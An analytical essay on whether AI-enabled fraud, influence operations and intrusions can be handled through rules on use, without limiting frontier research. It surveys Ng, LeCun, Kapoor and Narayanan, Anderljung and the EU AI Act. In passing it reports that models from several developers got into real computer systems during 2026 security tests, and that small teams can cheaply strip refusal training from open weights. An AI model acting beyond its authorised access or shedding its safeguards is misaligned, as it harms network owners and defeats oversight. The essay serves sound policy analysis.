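# Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation can be countered without restricting frontier AI research

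## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Criminals, state agencies and propagandists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer systems, swindle people and spread stories under false names. A common view in AI policy is that banks, software makers, online platforms and police can fight these harms where they occur, so governments need not limit research into more capable AI. Its best-known supporters include the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and it bears directly on the 2026 calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. The view relies on a distinction between research and use, but a model goes through several steps between the two, and some of them are hard to classify as either.

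### From training to use

A general-purpose model is a trained AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the life of such a model into six stages, which often overlap.

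Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed these data to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. When the network makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the base model for particular purposes in post-training, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising others. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They test both for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

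In the fourth stage, system integration, developers build a product by joining one or more models to other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer with little supervision. A system that works this way is called an AI agent. The same model can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on the software around it, and attackers, like companies, can write scaffolding.

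Release comes next. A company may offer a finished product, or a programming interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. With an interface, the model stays on the developer's own computers, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Alternatively, the company may publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards are easier to remove from these models, which are called open-weight. After release, developers monitor how people use the system, update it, and often use what they learn in further training.

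A company can also use a model before anyone outside sees it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It also reports that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Earlier writers limited internal use to systems available only inside the organisation that developed them. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use the same model. The narrower definition makes it easier to separate research from deployment, so internal use here means a developer's own use of a model that it has not released.

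Frontier research is work that trains or improves the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A deployed system is a model that its developer has made available to outside users as a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Ng drew a similar line in 2023 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He called a model under test in a company's data centre, with no end-user yet, "technology", and said it becomes an "application" once engineers build it into software for a particular purpose. Internal use doesn't fit neatly on either side of that line, since the model already has users and does real work but has no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, warns that "deploy" can often mean more than public release, and that some definitions expressly include a developer's internal use.

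### Fraud, influence operations and cyber intrusion

Fraud is deceiving someone for gain, usually into handing over money or something that leads to money, such as a password. With AI, a fraudster can imitate the voice or face of someone the victim trusts. Bengio and colleagues mention executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one.

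An influence operation is a covert, organised attempt to shift opinion or behaviour, often by a state, through false identities or false content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines such operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". They usually involve disinformation, which is the knowing spread of falsehoods, but they can also push true or slanted stories under a false name. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one example, a Russian operation that the company named "Dark Clark". Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that the operatives ran a fake research organisation and planted fabricated stories in legitimate news outlets,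 targeting Latin American countries. They used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to prepare reports for their superiors.

Cyber intrusion means entering a computer system without permission, typically through a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw an attacker can exploit. In October 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, detected an attack on its systems. A spokesman confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools and said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting the staff as a whole (Associated Press, *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says*, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Alexander Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026).

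The categories overlap. An email that tricks an employee into giving up a password uses the methods of fraud to break into a computer system. The distinction is still useful because banks, social media platforms and network administrators have different ways of stopping an attack.

### Why these harms are called near-term

The label "near-term" separates these harms from dangers that depend on what future AI may be able to do, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Fraud, influence operations and intrusions are already happening. Most also have identifiable victims, such as the company that paid the impostor or the institution whose payroll system went down. Influence operations have targets, but their victims are harder to identify because a reader who believed a planted story may never learn that it was planted. The damage is also hard to measure.

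They are also old crimes that AI has made cheaper. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, in *Evolution not revolution*, described both scammers and state propagandists as having "new tools to do the same old job". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took much the same view of intrusions in November 2026. The agency found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI were not new, but that the attacks were faster, more persistent and less costly.

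Attacks can become more common when they become cheaper. If an attack takes a skilled person a week, the attacker has to choose targets, and a small firm with poor security may go unnoticed for years. If an agent can do the same work for a few dollars, every such firm becomes worth trying. So a crime's age is some reason to expect familiar defences to work against it, but very little reason to expect the amount of it to stay the same. "Near-term" describes when the harm began and does not imply that it will stop changing.

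### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who argue that society can counter these harms without restricting research may mean either of two things, and both they and their critics often switch between the two meanings as they argue.

The weak claim is that defences can go ahead now, whatever governments decide about research. A bank can delay suspicious payments and a hospital can repair its old servers without waiting for an international agreement on AI. Defences here include resilience, the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb and recover from harm, so keeping good backups counts as a defence. Someone who wants a complete halt to frontier research can accept the weak claim.

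According to the strong claim, such defences are enough, so these harms give no reason to restrict research. A useful way to judge "enough" is by how much of the harm that remains after every sensible defence is in place would be prevented by limits on research. If limits would prevent a substantial part of it, the harm gives at least some reason for them. The strong claim survives if they would prevent almost none of it. "Enough" can hardly mean ending all harm, since no defence eliminates fraud and people can commit it without AI.

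A restriction on frontier research is a rule that stops, delays or caps the training or improvement of the most capable models. A rule that lets a company train any model but controls who may use it is a limit on deployment, though it can also discourage research, since a company that cannot sell a model has less reason to pay for training it. A duty to test a model or guard its weights falls between the two, because it regulates how research is done without necessarily slowing it.

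The strong claim covers only fraud, influence operations and intrusions, so a person may hold it and still favour limits on research because of biological weapons or loss of control. If the claim is false, that is a reason to restrict research, but it may be weaker than the reasons against, which include the medicines, scientific results and better defences that the research might bring.

### What the strong claim assumes

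Everyone agrees that defences exist. To get from there to the conclusion that these harms give no reason to restrict research takes four premises:

1. The harm occurs at the point of use, when somebody turns a model on a target, and someone can stop it there.
2. Defences work whichever model the attacker has.
3. Further frontier research adds little to the harm, or helps defenders as much as attackers.
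4. Research itself harms no outsiders.

The middle two premises partly substitute for each other. If a defence worked equally well against every possible model, it would hardly matter how good models became. Where defences depend on the attacker's model, the strong claim requires that better models either make little difference or help defenders as much as attackers. The premise about outsiders is separate from both, because it concerns harm that can happen before anyone misuses a released model.

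Case records are the natural way to test the premise that the harm can be stopped at the point of use. A good record would trace an incident from the attacker's first use of a model to the victim's loss and show who had a chance to intervene: the company hosting the model, a telephone network, a platform, a bank or the victim's own staff. Cases in which nobody had a realistic chance would count against the premise. A large share of attacks using open-weight models would also count against it, but only in part, because the others could still intervene without a hosting company. Such records are incomplete. Bengio and colleagues point out that most evidence on AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, and that embarrassment keeps many fraud victims from reporting it.

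A researcher could test whether a defence works against any model by holding the defence fixed and changing the model. For example, two defences against cloned voices are software that searches a recording for traces of synthesis and a company rule that staff must ring back on a known number before they make a payment. Better voice models may leave fewer traces, which would weaken the software, but the rule should hold up however good the imitation is. Trials against several generations of models would show which defences weaken as models improve. For intrusions, the researcher would set successive models against the same well-maintained network.

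The effect of further research is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers usually measure it with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. If the baseline is a search engine, the study can show only that AI helps fraudsters, which few people doubt. To measure what another year of frontier research contributed, researchers would have to compare the new model with last year's. They would have to run the same comparison for defenders, because the premise also holds if both sides gain equally. Specialists use the term offence–defence balance for whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

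Laboratory tasks are not actual crimes, so real-world statistics are also needed, but these are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues caution that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI assistance or merely better detection. A study that ends a few months after a capability first appears could also wrongly find no effect, because ordinary attackers may get the capability only when it reaches cheap or downloadable models.

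Whether research harms outsiders depends on events inside companies, such as tests that touch real systems, thefts of unreleased weights, and accidents during internal use. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had models that got into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. To judge how much such events matter, we need to know how often they happen, what damage they do, and whether better containment would have prevented them without limiting the research. Developers hold most of that information. Charnock and colleagues describe outside oversight of internal use as limited, so a shortage of reported incidents is only weak evidence that few occur.

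## The case for acting on misuse instead of research

In his 2023 statement to the US Senate, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor. The motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Nobody can say whether motors in general are safe, because that depends on what they drive, but a regulator can examine a blender, work out how it might hurt someone and write rules for blenders. Ng argued that AI does for intellectual work what motors do for physical work, so governments should likewise regulate the products built with it. He regarded a model that nobody has yet built into a product as "essentially a piece of math".

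### Risk and reach instead of size

Ng was objecting to rules that treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of its danger, as a recent White House executive order had done. He likened this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than the 2-horsepower motor of a powerful blender, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. Similarly, both small and large models can write disinformation or give bad medical advice.

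Ng proposed grading applications by risk and reach. AI in a medical device can cost lives, whereas a chat system may misinform people. A social media company with 100 million users can spread far more disinformation than a message board with 100, and a chatbot with 100 million users is riskier than a research project that tests one on 100. Companies with many users would have to disclose more about what their products do, which they can usually afford. He also wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop realistic risk scenarios. Burdensome rules on the technology itself would slow its good uses and hurt open-source developers most. He suspected some large companies of exaggerating the dangers to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

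Reach is a sensible measure when a product harms its own users or a platform carries lies to its audience. It works badly for network intrusions, because an attacker who runs an intrusion agent alone counts as one user, however many networks the agent enters. Rules on applications bind people who build applications openly, such as medical device makers, but a fraudster will not apply for approval. Ng's position therefore depends on a third party, such as a bank or a platform, that is able to intervene and can be made to do so.

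Ng also recommended estimating the probability of a particular danger by listing the steps that must all happen, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. His example was AI wiping out humanity within a century. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it gains the means at less than 1 in 100, for a total of less than 1 in 10 million. He called the figures hypothetical and some of the assumptions debatable. He gave no such calculation for cyberattacks, arguing instead that defenders gain when vulnerabilities become easier to find.

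### LeCun and the value of research

LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs, has held much the same position for at least five years. In 2021 he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", in an interview The Star published as *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. In April 2023 he and Ng held an online discussion to oppose an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more advanced than GPT-4. "I'm all for regulating products that get in the hands of people," he said, according to VentureBeat, but he argued that regulating research and development would only reduce the knowledge needed to make the technology better and safer. He expected later systems to have new designs that people could control more easily.

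Ng thinks a limit on research targets the wrong thing, while LeCun thinks it would also do harm, because a pause would leave society with its current flawed models and nobody working on replacements. The strength of LeCun's objection depends on which research is limited. Some work makes systems easier to control and some mainly makes them more capable, and a rule could in principle slow only the second kind. LeCun would presumably reply that nobody can separate the two in advance, since he expects safety to come from new designs rather than repairs to old ones.

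LeCun (2023) later told the Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, that AI was as foundational as the microprocessor or the internet, and that people would use it for good and bad ends. Bad actors had tried to use new technology before, he said, citing phishing scams and misinformation. He argued that sharing models openly lets outsiders find their weaknesses, though he did not think every model should be open. He also welcomed standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails. Testers can do this before a model has any users, so even LeCun's position leaves room for some oversight of research.

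By January 2026 he had left Meta, and his advice was blunter. "Do not regulate research and development," he told a group of British parliamentarians. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reproduces part of his evidence. He warned that such rules cause regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up protecting the big companies it was meant to control. But he wanted rules wherever the deployment of AI may greatly affect people's rights.

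That June, the United States was blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. LeCun compared the block to a ban on the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). His 2023 remarks alone might have suggested that he would tolerate it, since it concerned who could use finished models. He evidently accepts rules about what a product may do to people more readily than rules about who may have it. That narrows the defences he would support, because controlling access is one way to keep a capable model from attackers.

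The summer's incidents, in which several companies' models reached real systems during tests, did not change LeCun's mind about slowing down either. He had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul two weeks later, he gave reasons that bear more directly on misuse, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He thought developing AI with proper safety standards was safer than building jets.

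### When a government response is extraordinary

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more political version of the case. It builds on their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which classed AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but still "normal". The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers, so governments may need extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the institute, which began by asking what makes a rule extraordinary.

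An intervention can be extraordinary in three ways. It may be precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of expected harm rather than harm that has already occurred. It may burden people who are not directly responsible, as when a limit on releases falls on an AI company instead of the criminals who misuse its model. And it may bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. Each is a matter of degree. One can be enough to make an intervention extraordinary, but an intervention with more of them needs a stronger justification. It is also harder to justify if a less restrictive measure would address the same risk.

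If a legislature capped the size of training runs to reduce cyberattacks, it would do so through an ordinary law, without bypassing the normal legislative process. The cap would burden AI companies for what criminals do. It is less clear whether the cap would be precautionary, because attacks are already happening, but it would target the additional attacks that future models might make possible.

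I doubt that the mark about responsibility can carry much weight alone.

The law often burdens people who did not cause a harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) mentions the US rule that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security. Resilience also imposes such burdens, as when a hospital, which has less money than an AI company, pays to replace its old servers because of what criminals do.

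### Nuclear weapons, encryption and resilience

The essay's stronger part concerns nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely. For nuclear weapons this took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known, hostile states can match the leading models within months, and the public can soon download similar ones. A government that insisted on nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then access through programming interfaces, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

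Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cryptography. The US government put export controls on encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their communications from the police. It also proposed compulsory back doors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also cite a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

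In both episodes, officials underestimated the harm a restriction would do. They are weaker evidence about limits on frontier training, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful for breaking in as for making repairs. Encryption code was also short enough for protesters to wear the source code of the RSA algorithm on T-shirts, whereas training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which a government can count. Once a model's weights are public, though, it spreads much as the encryption code did. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence against trying to recall a released model than against limiting the training of the next one.

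Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience as the alternative. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, nobody restricted access to the internet. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested and repaired their software more often. The response to fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, was the same. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could, yet anyone could download them.

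Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that this went smoothly. For a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they accept that government action might have reduced the damage. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk now. They say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also describe the US government as bad at the work resilience needs, such as funding, legislation and coordination between agencies. This matters a good deal for the strong claim, because even adequate defences can't protect anyone until governments build them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extraordinary measures to follow if policymakers do not invest.

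Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, as they launched a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as slow organisations and regulation, that delay its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the power seriously and neglect the bottlenecks, so the critics concentrate on slowing the technology. Others see the bottlenecks and want to keep existing institutions as they are. The three researchers say they take both seriously. They expect capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

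Bottlenecks in adopting AI reduce the risk of sudden unemployment, but not the risk of crime. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their earlier essay that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital must, so the friction that delays AI's effect on the economy also delays the hospital's defences, while its attackers can use a new model on the day they get it.

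### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why resilience is attractive, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for planning it. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Interventions at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation covers interventions at the later steps and takes three forms. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

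Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular victim.

| Link in the chain | What happens | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Offer it only through an interface and close abusers' accounts |
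| Use | A criminal automates messages to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: hide staff contact details, punish offenders |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into sensitive files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious mail, require a colleague's approval for access |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones |

As with cloned voices, some of these defences weaken as the attacker's model improves, because staff who have learned to notice odd messages will see fewer that look odd. The rule that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files still works when the message is perfect, at least until the attacker can fool two people as easily as one. False documents also keep some value, although a capable model may help the buyer spot them. A firm that wants protection against future models would do well to spend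 first on the approval rule.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities. They compare it to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and adapt to warming. They want more adaptation partly because limits grow harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Any rule that applies above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and even private citizens. But a limit on frontier research would apply to relative ability, following the leading models as they improve, and Bernardi and colleagues say limits of that kind may remain workable for longer.

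Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, so a programme's success against today's models does not show that it would work against next year's. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI moves much faster. They therefore recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model so that people have time to adapt. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

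### Weighing a restriction against lost uses

Kapoor and Narayanan ask how unusual a restriction is. Anderljung and Hazell ask instead how much harm it prevents for each benefit it destroys. Almost any measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They express it as the product of two ratios:

- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
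- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the cost of running it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that people misuse a model 1,000 times a year, doing an average of $10,000 of harm each time, and use it legitimately a million times, with an average benefit of $100. The total harm is $10 million and the total benefit is $100 million, so the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 60% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 3, because the filter prevents $6 million of harm and sacrifices $2 million of benefit. A rule that kept the model from existing would prevent every misuse and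 every legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio would be 1 and its product 0.1. It would sacrifice $100 million of benefit to prevent $10 million of harm.

This is why limits on research do badly on the test unless a model's misuse does more harm than its legitimate use does good. They could do even worse if criminals turned to a foreign model while law-abiding users went without. But the comparison changes if a limit only delays a model, because defenders may be able to use the extra time to prevent some of the harm, and the benefits still arrive later. The comparison should also count only the benefits and harms that the next model adds, which few people can estimate before anyone has trained it.

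Anderljung and Hazell agree that restrictions on capabilities are often blunt. A developer who sees a request for the best ways to hack a network cannot easily tell whether it comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, while someone who intervenes later knows more about the situation. Anderljung and Hazell consider such restrictions warranted when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists. They give the example of nuclear weapons, where later measures are weak because hardly anyone can defend against one. The restrictions they consider range from filters and checks on users to limits on the computing power needed to build a model.

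For spear phishing, their analysis mostly favours action at the point of use. A phishing email may look just like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write one would often refuse the other. They suggest offering advanced models only through an interface, where the developer can log suspicious requests and restrict repeat offenders. Identifying AI-written text was not reliable enough to help much. A 2023 OpenAI classifier caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. They thought the most effective measures might be mail filters that detect danger signs, such as a sender's address that closely resembles a known contact's. These filters work whether or not a machine wrote the message. Their test for when restrictions are justified therefore gives little support for limiting research because of phishing. The result could be different for automated intrusion, where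 a single misuse can do far more harm.

### Three problems for rules on use

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that rules on use are not sufficient for models that might pose severe risks to public safety, such as those with unprecedented offensive cyber abilities or those skilled at producing individually tailored disinformation. It gives three reasons for intervening while a company is still developing such a model.

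The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that nobody can fully predict or test what a model will be able to do. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users can also add abilities after release by giving the model tools or training it further. LeCun expects gradual progress, but even if he is right about AI as a whole, the one skill an attacker needs could still improve abruptly.

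Deployed models are also hard to make safe, because users keep finding ways around safeguards and the harmfulness of a request often depends on facts that the developer cannot see. Copywriting, for example, is as useful to a propagandist as it is to a company. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, as LeCun rightly says, but Bernardi and colleagues cite work showing that small teams with access to the model's weights can cheaply remove such training.

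The proliferation problem is that using a model costs far less than creating it, so many more people can misuse a capability than could have developed it. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted them on public websites within about a week. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it. Rules for hospitals or power companies would not bind criminals or hostile governments that obtained a leaked or stolen model.

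Anderljung and colleagues want safety standards, reports to regulators, outside scrutiny, and risk assessments that determine whether and how a company may release a model. They also consider licences for deployment and possibly for development. Most of their proposals would not halt research, but one example they give of stricter future standards, avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations, would limit it directly. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so Ng and LeCun could see the plan as the regulatory capture they warn about. That concern is a reason to examine how a licence would affect small competitors, but it does not make safeguards harder to remove or weights harder to steal.

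### Is capability like horsepower?

Ng conceded that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, so even horsepower affects which harms are possible. A blender motor, for example, cannot power a lorry used to attack a crowd. Ng's examples obscure this because he describes the harms so broadly. "Generate disinformation" covers both a clumsy paragraph and a campaign that answers thousands of readers individually.

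When a task has many steps, improving a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the whole task. If an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time and cannot retry will complete the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. An attack that was hardly worth trying becomes one that usually succeeds. Ng recommends the same multiplication for estimating risk. He used it to show how small a danger could be, but each of the numbers may rise as models improve.

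A motor also does nothing until an engineer builds a machine around it, and Ng wants regulators to act at that stage. But a chatbot or coding agent is a finished machine without a fixed purpose. Users supply the purpose in a sentence, and they may use the same product to repair one network and attack another. Regulating that application for everything it might do comes close to regulating the model.

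The best answer on Ng's side is that an attack still needs things no model can supply by itself. A fraudster needs a bank to release the money, a propagandist needs an audience, and an intruder needs a flaw that nobody has repaired. If a defender reduces the chance of success at just one of the 20 steps to 1 in 1,000, the attack will almost certainly fail, even if the model performs the other steps perfectly. More capable models also bring greater benefits, so the harm from misuse need not grow relative to the benefits. A model's size also remains a poor measure of its danger, since developers can soon get the same performance from much less computation.

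Supporters of rules on development can accept the point about size. Anderljung and colleagues suggested computing power only as an initial way to pick out the models that deserve attention, and wanted tests of what each model can do. Such a test is more like certifying a jet engine, which aviation authorities do separately from certifying the aircraft, than like limiting horsepower. The supporters' best reply to the argument about the missing step is that defenders have to find a step that stays blocked as models improve, and have to block it everywhere. A bank can delay a suspicious payment whatever model the fraudster used. But a small hospital that relies on nobody noticing its unpatched servers has no such step, because a more capable model would find them.

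## Where the law separates research from deployed systems

Ng and LeCun want governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Several legislatures have enacted versions of that distinction, but they draw the line in different places. Under the newest statutes, some duties begin when a company starts a large training run.

### The European Union's research exclusions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly regulates products. Most of its duties fall on "providers", who develop AI systems or models and place them on the market or put them into service. Placing on the market means supplying a product in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, including by the provider itself.

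Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If a laboratory builds and uses a model only to predict how proteins fold, the Act does not apply to it, even if scientists use it daily for years. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, so it also protects a company working on a commercial chatbot, but only until release. According to Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, both exclusions exist because the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development.

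Academics can lose this protection without noticing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that AI researchers routinely publish their work on platforms such as GitHub alongside their papers, and that the Act's drafters did not allow for this. A model that anyone can download looks a lot like a product, although a university that charges nothing can argue that it is not acting in the course of business.

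The exclusion for development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning a planned trial outside the laboratory, such as a bank trying a new credit-scoring system on actual applicants. If the Act classes the system as high-risk, as it does many systems used in lending, recruitment and policing, the company needs an approved test plan and usually the consent of the people involved. Because the rule covers planned trials, it is poorly suited to accidents, such as the several laboratory exercises that reached real companies' networks by mistake in the summer of 2026.

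*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both exclusions unchanged. It lets companies test more kinds of product in real-world conditions and postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

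That ban is close to what Ng recommends. According to its preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the law only if it markets or puts into service a system that is meant to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

### Duties that begin with training

For general-purpose models, some of the Act's duties start earlier. As a working test, the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which the Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure.

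If a specialised chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York, in about 290 days. A developer with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days, so a fixed threshold covers more companies as they buy more hardware.

A company has to reserve this much hardware well in advance, so it usually knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold. Article 52 requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold as systemic-risk models. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August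 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access, fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and request a model's withdrawal from the market.

The early deadline is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a literal reading, a half-trained model is not yet a general-purpose model, so its developer has nothing to notify. The Commission considers that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That makes sense if the provider plans to sell the model, but the basis for the duty is less clear if it plans to keep the model for itself.

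The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the Act. It is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed it to show that they comply. Signatories commit to assess risks along the entire life of a model, and to proceed with development only if the systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A signatory that found an unacceptable risk during training would therefore have to stop until it had reduced the risk. This would restrict research, although the company assesses the risk itself.

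### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could use a model for years without ever releasing it. The Act does not mention internal use by name. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers it.

The main argument that the Act covers unreleased systems is that its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On that reading, an American company whose Paris staff worked with an unreleased system would be a provider under the Act. The Act can also apply when someone in the EU uses a system's output, wherever the system runs.

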